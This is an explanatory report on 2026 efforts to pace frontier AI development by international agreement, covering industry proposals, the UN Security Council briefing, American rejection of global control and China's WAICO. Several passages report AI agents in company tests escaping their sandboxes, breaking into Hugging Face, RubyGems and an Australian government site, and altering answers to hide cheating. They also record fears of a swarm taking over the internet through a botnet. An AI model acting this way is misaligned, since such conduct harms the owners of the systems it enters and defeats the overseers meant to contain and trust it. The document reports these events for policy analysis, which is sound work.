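# Limiting frontier AI by international agreement: the divide between the powers and the place of developing countries

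## What pacing frontier AI means and how it became a diplomatic question

Pacing frontier AI means deliberately slowing or timing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work and public oversight can keep up. The idea predates the term. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but no major developer stopped. In 2026 the call to slow down came this time from employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies. They wanted the means to do it, and because their competitors were in more than one country, they took the request to governments. By September it had reached the UN Security Council, whose members wanted very different things.

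### What a limit could restrict

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers build one by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The first stage of this work is called pretraining. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform over the whole training run.

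A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as the skill to break into well-defended networks without human help, that triggers a duty, a review or a halt. A compute limit is easier to apply before training, because anyone who knows the chips and the length of a training run can estimate its FLOP, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone tests it.

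Talk of "slowing AI" covers at least four measures, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Safety testing requires a developer to examine a model, and perhaps to show outsiders the results, but lets work on the next model continue. A release limit keeps a finished model, or some of its abilities, from the public, though the company can still use it in-house. Elon Musk meant this kind of limit when he endorsed pacing in September. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from deployment. A training limit bars a developer from starting a training run, or from taking a model past an agreed level, until certain safeguards exist. A full halt stops all frontier development. A pause, the strictest form of pacing, is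 a halt that lasts for a period or until a condition is met.

The difference between limiting release and limiting training began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026. The agents that caused the year's best-known incident were running in a company's internal test, so a rule about public release would not have applied to them.

Any limit on training would directly restrict very few countries. A report of November 2025 estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published earlier that year by Pilz and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the same American and Chinese figures, based on some 500 large computing clusters. It counts each cluster by location, regardless of who owns or rents it, and estimates that its list covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity. The shares are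 therefore rough, and secretive Chinese operators may be undercounted. A fivefold advantage in compute also does not produce a fivefold advantage in models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, two countries hold around nine-tenths of the compute that a training limit would restrict, while the results would affect nearly two hundred others.

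### Why the companies began asking

During 2026, several AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent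 had entered a government website in June and opened files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

None of these episodes did great damage, but they mattered as evidence because leading developers' own systems behaved this way during testing, in companies with large safety staffs.

A second worry had already led to a collective statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need the option to buy time, but every company and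 country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The statement makes a modest request. Its signatories do not call for a slowdown now, and they name no threshold, date or institution. People could sign it whether they thought a slowdown premature or overdue, which helps explain why the list is long and includes so many senior people. Some of the personal comments beside the statement go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" that the parties must coordinate to slow. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, holds that the plan works only internationally and that a bad version could make matters worse.

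Amodei had earlier asked for the option to slow AI development, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents does, that is, agents whose behaviour departs from what their makers intend. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to seize the entire internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

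His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices during training as well as in finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
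3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The 2023 call for a pause made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argues that today's models would be worth an extra year or two of study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that a Western slowdown does not give China the lead. China would therefore be under tighter restrictions while it negotiated the cooperation that step three requires.

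Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race but objected to AI companies setting the terms for pacing it. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company has an interest in rules that slow everyone while it is ahead. That is a good reason not to leave the terms to the companies, though it does not refute the argument for pacing, which depends on the risks. Amodei partly accepts this point, since his second and third steps depend on governments.

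### What the developers have done since

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the promise on evaluators within days. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as coming at "a real competitive cost". On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on self-regulation.

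In November OpenAI's leaders proposed a specific measure. Pachocki called on developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can track perplexity during training, which makes it attractive as a basis for limits. But it depends on which text is tested and how the model divides that text into units, so rivals would first have to agree on a common test. It also does not directly show whether a model can, say, design a pathogen, so OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other evaluations. Mint's *Sam Altman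 joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki left open what the first limit should be and when it would apply.

Anthropic's contribution, announced on 30 November, was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

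*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original date before Anthropic's delay or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, more than a month before presenting it as a safety measure. The earlier disclosure makes the delay look less like a fresh sacrifice, but false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the company very probably did move something. The delay limits one training run and leaves the rest of the business running, and Anthropic put new models on sale in September and November. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks has become about twice as fast in a year.

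Anthropic says that the promised evaluators have started work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the companies are doing something useful but giving less than the employee-like access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. If an American company hesitates to give an American nonprofit that access, inspection between rival states will be even harder.

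In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but now proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Regulators could block a release or an internal training run if they judged its risks unacceptable. One of the speed limits would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next; Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. In the terms set out above, the proposal combines tests, release limits and training limits without a general halt, and it would bind only American companies.

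### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

The companies had made the international part of their case in New York two months earlier. France, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September, convened a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. As permanent members, the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

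The meeting was the Council's first devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, and NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) records an informal dialogue as recently as 2 September. A European diplomat explained the choice of venue by asking whether algorithms interacting with one another might some day start a war.

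Four people briefed the Council: Altman, Amodei, the Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025.

Bengio asked for the most, calling for frontier AI to be licensed so that a developer would need permission before going ahead. He told the ambassadors that the summer's agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He also rejected the companies' main excuse, that they would slow down if they could. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race is "not a law of nature", and he argued that the companies are able to slow down. Events since then partly support him, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else. But they did so only for weeks, and both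 say that competition makes longer delays costly, a difficulty that an international agreement would have to remove.

Altman called for common standards and cooperation between rivals. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that the standards would cover capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and would come from democratic processes and governments answerable to their people. He warned that people could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use the strongest models to impose its will on everyone else. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that countries that compete and dislike each other have cooperated before in the face of a powerful new technology. His insistence on accountable governments is in tension with his appeal for cooperation,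 since China would have to be one of the partners.

Amodei kept his requests small enough for every Security Council member to accept. He proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds verification (checking by agreed means that a party keeps its commitments) and an international system for reporting serious incidents. In the published accounts of their remarks, neither he nor Altman asked the Council to cap training, although Amodei had written eleven days earlier that the industry must slow down.

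Delangue, by contrast, saw unequal access to powerful AI as the greatest danger, dpa-AFX reports, though he also wanted more transparency and stronger rules for disclosing incidents. He warned that attackers may have better tools than the people they attack, and that a handful of companies and countries may hold powerful AI that all others lack. He therefore defended open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. His company, Hugging Face, had fought off OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, which was awkward for Washington. This was perhaps the most relevant testimony of the day for countries without a frontier industry, since a limit that keeps dangerous abilities from careless users may also leave very few with the means to defend themselves.

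### More than two camps

States usually bring such disputes to international bodies in groups, and four groups recur in this one. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all wealthy democracies. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted others, including Ethiopia and Indonesia. The G77 is the negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, where it often speaks jointly with China. "Middle powers" is a looser term for states that have economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier AI industry. Several of them support a Finnish–Norwegian appeal for common standards and an international institution.

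These countries divide roughly into an American bloc and a Chinese one on compute, but not on rules. The United States rejects global control of AI, while France, its G7 partner, called in the same Council meeting for an international framework to regulate the technology. A training limit would affect BRICS members China and Ethiopia quite differently, because only China trains frontier models. India belongs to both BRICS and the G77, and has its own AI industry to protect. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which opened a conversation that does not include the countries assumed to follow them.

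## The United States' case against global control

The day before the Security Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Arab News, though he added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. He also announced that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", saying that the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. American officials who speak of superintelligence therefore mean AI in general, whereas most researchers use the word only for AI far beyond human ability.

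Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that prosperity would come from sovereign nations that adopt the technology, responsible companies that build it and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted that AI is advancing rapidly but did not see this as a reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, dpa-AFX reports.

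The United States held this position before the incidents of summer 2026, and the escaped agents did not change it. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive commentary, reports that Kratsios told the same Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. He repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Who should make the rules

Kratsios's main argument is that each country should make its own laws. He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and he told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." Voters can remove lawmakers who ban too much or too little, but they cannot remove the staff of an international regulator, which would also answer to unelected governments. Countries also differ in how much growth they would give up for safety, and national laws let each choose for itself.

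The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, replies that national measures are insufficient because AI systems and their risks cross borders, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. One example is the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website. Australia's parliament can regulate what OpenAI sells in Australia, but it has little power over what the company tests in California, and Australians do not vote for Congress. If every legislature rules only for its own people, people outside the United States have no say in the rules for building American systems that harm them.

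An international limit also need not bypass elected lawmakers, since the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, a stricter requirement than for an ordinary law. The argument also assumes that the national legislature will act, but 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) notes that Trump holds that the United States needs no new rules specifically for AI. Kratsios's principle concerns who should make the rules and does not justify making so few.

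### Regulating what nobody understands

Kratsios also told the Council that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. This is a better argument against international rules than against national ones. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and developers then find a way to get the same dangerous abilities from a smaller run. A parliament can amend its law in months, but any party to the treaty could block a new limit because the old one suited its own companies.

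Ignorance can also be a reason for restraint. In the same meeting, Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the builder, as medicines regulation does. Regulators often approve or refuse a drug without knowing how it acts in the body, because they can require the manufacturer to show trial results.

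Some rules need very little understanding of the technology. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. A government can require such reports without knowing why the agents misbehaved, and the reports would help it find out. Kratsios's point is therefore a much stronger argument against fixing detailed technical limits in a treaty than against reporting duties or outside tests.

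### The lead over China and the cost of delay

The day before his speech to the Assembly, Trump wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In the speech, he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". His ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, drew the policy conclusion in a television interview, saying that Washington could not "put a throttle on our innovators", according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*.

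The United States' case is stronger if Trump is wrong about the size of the lead. With a lead of several years, the United States could slow down for six months and stay ahead. If the lead is only six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a pause that China did not observe could use up most of it. The first system able to automate AI research might then belong to a government that Washington trusts even less than it trusts its own companies. People who take the dangers of AI very seriously have reason to care about that outcome.

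Restrictions can also send customers to the competitor, as when Hugging Face chose a Chinese model for its defence. ERR's *Tehisarufirmade juhid hoiatasid ÜRO-d kasvavate ohtude eest* adds that Chinese models are gaining users worldwide partly because they cost less.

All of this counts against the United States slowing down alone. A limit that both countries kept would leave the American lead roughly where it was, and common safeguards would remove the advantage of a less restricted rival. The argument about China is that Beijing might not agree to a limit, or might cheat without being caught. Those are reasonable concerns, but an official who raises them has already accepted that a mutual limit might be worth having.

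The argument from growth would apply even if China had no AI industry. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and says that he will not "stifle" it. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts the planned infrastructure spending of the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, about three times the cost of the Moon landing. Much of that money would earn nothing during a long halt. A slowdown would also delay discoveries that could help people who are ill now, while the catastrophe it guards against may never happen. Amodei himself told the Council about a molecular machine, found with the help of his company's AI, that he said might one day be useful in gene therapy.

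In support of this, Trump told the Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* points out that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate. The comparison also misdescribes who is giving the warning. Many of those who fear AI run or work for the companies that build it, and they would lose money if governments acted on their warnings.

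The better reply is that a six-week delay to one model postpones its benefits by about six weeks, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent. Even a lesser disaster could turn the public against the industry for years. How much delay is justified depends on how likely these outcomes are and whether the delay would make them less likely. Trump discussed neither question in his speech. Kratsios at least listed his government's safety measures: it has worked with frontier companies on testing, set up clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. These are useful, but none limits what a company may train or run in-house.

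### The fear of drift

Anews quotes Kratsios as telling the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". The worry is that dialogue could grow into an institution step by step. States first agree to talk about incidents, then to define them in the same way. Soon they need a secretariat to collect the reports and inspectors to check them, and by then a government that objects looks as if it has something to hide. If Washington wants to avoid this, it has some reason to be careful about agreeing even to talk about incidents.

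There are signs of such growth. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes knowledge of cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain and so falls within the Security Council's responsibilities. This argument matters because the Council can bind every UN member.

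The United States can veto any binding Security Council decision on AI, and General Assembly resolutions would not bind it, so the UN cannot gain control of American AI companies without American consent. Other governments could still influence those companies indirectly by adopting a common standard that the companies had to meet to sell in their countries. Staying out of the talks would not prevent this, and other governments would set the standard without the United States.

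### What Washington offers instead

Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to use international cooperation mainly for sharing best practice, Hürriyet Daily News reports. At home the administration relies on existing law and companies' promises. The main one is the White House Accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

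Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report of the signing describes it as legally unenforceable. An auditor may well find that a company has skipped its own checks, and the embarrassment might make the company change. If it does not, the Accord gives no official the power to fine it or stop a training run. Six days before the signing, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

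The United States offers other countries American technology. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order promoting the export of what Kratsios (2025) called full-stack packages in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*. These packages cover every layer an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications, so a government could buy the whole system from American suppliers.

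Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* traces the policy to a lesson from 5G mobile networks. The Chinese company Huawei became the usual supplier in much of the world, and when Washington later warned of security risks, many governments found Huawei's equipment too hard to replace. The administration wants American AI to become the default before Chinese AI does.

In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as a way to help countries be independent. He argued that no country can realistically build every part of AI for itself. "Real AI sovereignty", he said, means owning and using the best technology for one's own people, without first trying and failing to become self-sufficient. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he also reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed the previous administration's "diffusion framework", export rules that had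 put India in a second tier of partners. According to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the United States offered a corps of volunteer technical experts for public services, and finance through the World Bank and two US government lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. India and the United States signed an AI partnership at the same summit.

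A health ministry that wants a working system next year may gain more from American exports than from a seat on a UN committee. But the lesson of 5G applies to American equipment too. A country that cannot easily replace its supplier is in a weak position when the supplier raises prices or the supplier's government changes policy, and Washington still decides who may buy the most advanced American chips. Exports also meet only the demand for access to AI, not the demand for control over dangers such as agents that escape from a test in another country.

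### Argentina's version

Argentina opposes early regulation even though it has no frontier industry or lead over China to protect. President Javier Milei objects on free-market grounds. At Davos in January 2024, he argued that governments destroy the source of economic growth when they regulate successful companies to correct supposed market failures. By that reasoning, rules written before a technology has done much harm are especially bad, because their economic cost is immediate and nobody has yet measured the harm they are meant to prevent. In September 2024, his government dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement whose digital annex deals with AI governance.

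Argentina does not dominate AI, so critics cannot dismiss Milei's case as a leader protecting its position. But he has another interest in opposing control, because he has tried to attract AI companies by promising light regulation, and strict rules elsewhere make that promise more valuable. His argument is also weakest for models run abroad, the ones Argentina is most exposed to. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable if a government can act once the evidence arrives, but Argentina could do little about a dangerous model in an American or Chinese data centre.

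### Disagreement inside the United States

Many American legislators want more regulation than Trump does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. California passed a law that year requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and that the country needs a single national standard, which is a fair point if Congress writes one. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported.

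Little of this contradicts what Kratsios told the Security Council. State legislators and senators who want stricter American law are doing what he said elected representatives should do. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagree with him more directly, because they asked the US government to support an international effort. Amodei's position is somewhere between the two. He signed the Accord and has since asked for a binding American law, while still hoping for coordination abroad.

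### Whether any international limit is acceptable

Kratsios rejected a pause and new global structures together, but it is possible to want one without the other. Washington has shown it will negotiate about AI with a single rival. Before Xi Jinping's visit in September, Waltz said the two presidents might agree on narrow guardrails covering the spread of algorithms, nuclear weapons systems and human oversight of military command. The visit produced the channel for reporting AI incidents. A year earlier, Trump had also told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, using an AI verification system.

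The United States has also accepted limits on its most important technologies without a global regulator. Guterres reminded the Assembly that strategic rivals managed shared dangers during the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each restricted their own missile defences, and the US Senate approved the treaty.

Most of the American arguments are weaker against a treaty between the United States and China alone. Elected senators would vote on it, and China would have to slow down as well. With only two parties, it would be easier to amend as researchers learned more, and it would not have to create an institution that could expand. The objection that limits would reduce growth would remain, and Waltz raised it in the same interview in which he welcomed guardrails with Beijing. The administration can accept incident reports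 and human control of nuclear weapons at almost no cost to American AI companies, but a cap on training would cost them a great deal. Neither Trump nor Kratsios has said what evidence of danger would justify a cap.

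## China's case for shared governance without technological monopoly, and Russia's variant

A cap on training would need both China and the United States to agree. Chinese diplomats talk about governing AI far more readily than American officials do. China wants all states to make the rules, preferably at the UN, and objects to any country or company keeping the technology to itself. Most of its proposals concern who takes part and who benefits, and leave open whether anyone should build frontier models more slowly.

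### The initiative and the action plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Under the initiative's principles, every state, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. States should not form exclusive groups to hold others back, or disrupt the supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. On safety, China called for testing matched to a system's level of risk and for AI that always stays under human control. It also supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

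China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan, "Winning the Race". Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen areas concern developing and using AI, including networks and data centres, training data, open-source software, and uses in industry and public services. The part on safety proposes risk assessments, exchanges of information about threats and an emergency response system, but the plan sets no limit on a model's size or abilities.

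Chinese officials say that development and security deserve equal weight, and there is a good argument for treating them together. A country without its own engineers and computers cannot test the AI it imports, so it has to take the seller's word that a system is safe. Governments are also more likely to keep rules they helped to write, especially if they expect to gain from the technology. If a few rich countries write the rules among themselves, the others will suspect that safety is an excuse for protecting a lead. But the formula does not settle whether development or security gives way when they conflict, so a government can oppose almost any costly safety rule in the name of development.

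### Fu Cong's statement to the Security Council

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, made China's case more bluntly to the Security Council in September 2026. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue digital hegemony and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, dpa-AFX reports. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). In his view, such groups turn technology into a political tool, hold back smaller countries and split technical standards, which leaves systems unable to work together and everyone less secure.

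He also objected to American pressure on other governments to avoid Chinese suppliers. Every state, he said, has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and market principles, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. This principle implies that governments may also buy American technology, so China would have to win customers on price and quality.

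The argument about standards bears most on safety. If American and Chinese laboratories test for different dangers in different ways, a pass in one country means little in the other, and nobody can compare incident reports that use different definitions. But split standards did not cause the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that one company ran under its own rules, and they would have escaped even if China and the United States had agreed on every technical standard.

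In a Security Council debate in November, Fu asked governments to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and to avoid defining national security too broadly, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad. The wording resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. But the treaty also requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and Fu's version so far includes no matching duty.

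### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

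Eight more states joined within weeks, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37. Sixteen are in Asia, where the list counts Russia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not India. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed. A Chinese research centre estimates that the members have nearly half the world's people. By UN population figures, the share is closer to two-fifths, and well over a third of those people live in China.

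WAICO's Council makes its decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes three priorities: building up members' AI skills, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards. This could matter more over time, because a developer would find it easier to sell in dozens of countries if its systems already met their shared standard. WAICO is closer to a development agency with an interest in standards than to a regulator, since none of these functions involves licensing a model, inspecting a laboratory or stopping a training run.

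By the end of 2026 the organisation had barely begun. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when the standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would work to get it running, Yicai (2026) reports. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though that may be the date of the Russian decree alone.

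WAICO is somewhat at odds with China's insistence on the UN as the main venue. Its headquarters are in China, and the Chinese government holds the treaty and receives each country's acceptance. Chinese officials answer that the new body will support the UN, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has given that claim some support. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. SESEC is more doubtful. It sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese work on an alternative to existing institutions, and compares it to the Belt and Road.

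### What China offers developing countries

China's most useful contribution so far is probably the open-weight models published by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, the kind that Delangue defended at the Security Council. A university in Nairobi can train one of these models further on Swahili texts and run it on its own machines without a foreign supplier's permission. If relations with China deteriorate, the university still has the model. The American export packages offer a more complete service, but the buyer depends on the supplier for much longer.

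China offers developing countries training and diplomatic support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping these countries build AI skills, which the United States co-sponsored. China then promised them ten training programmes by the end of 2025. It now also promises joint research and policy exchanges through WAICO. Elbalad reports that in October 2026 Fu asked for developing countries to receive more money and technology and to have an equal part in writing international rules.

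Running an open-weight model still takes chips, electricity and expertise, which many WAICO members lack. The model may also reflect its maker's choices. Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to respect "core socialist values", and some Chinese models avoid subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real variety or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

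Open models also make some limits harder to enforce. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded the parameters, no authority can recover every copy. A release limit would therefore have to apply before publication, and China would have to accept that some models are too dangerous to share. Its support for open models need not prevent this, since Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed for commercial reasons.

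### Would China slow frontier development?

China's support for governance does not show whether it would accept slower development. The Russian technology site CNews (2026), drawing on Politico, reported that Fu had called for restrictions at the Security Council, but the words it quotes are milder. He wanted a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards, better regulation and measures for emergencies. A country could adopt all of these without slowing its laboratories.

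At the same meeting, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot came much closer to calling for pacing. Xinhua reports that he said AI's abilities must grow in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, which implies that development must wait if understanding falls behind. In a November commentary, Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, also describes technology as speeding ahead of governance, but concludes that governance "cannot wait and cannot be slow". In other words, governments should catch up; the commentary does not ask developers to slow down.

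Other Chinese statements go further than people abroad often assume. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI must "remain under human control", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Xi said in Washington a year later that China and the United States were both responsible for ensuring this, Hürriyet Daily News reports. An official Chinese safety framework of September 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles. These officials evidently take the danger seriously, or want others to think so. Their statements neither commit China to stopping a training run nor rule it out.

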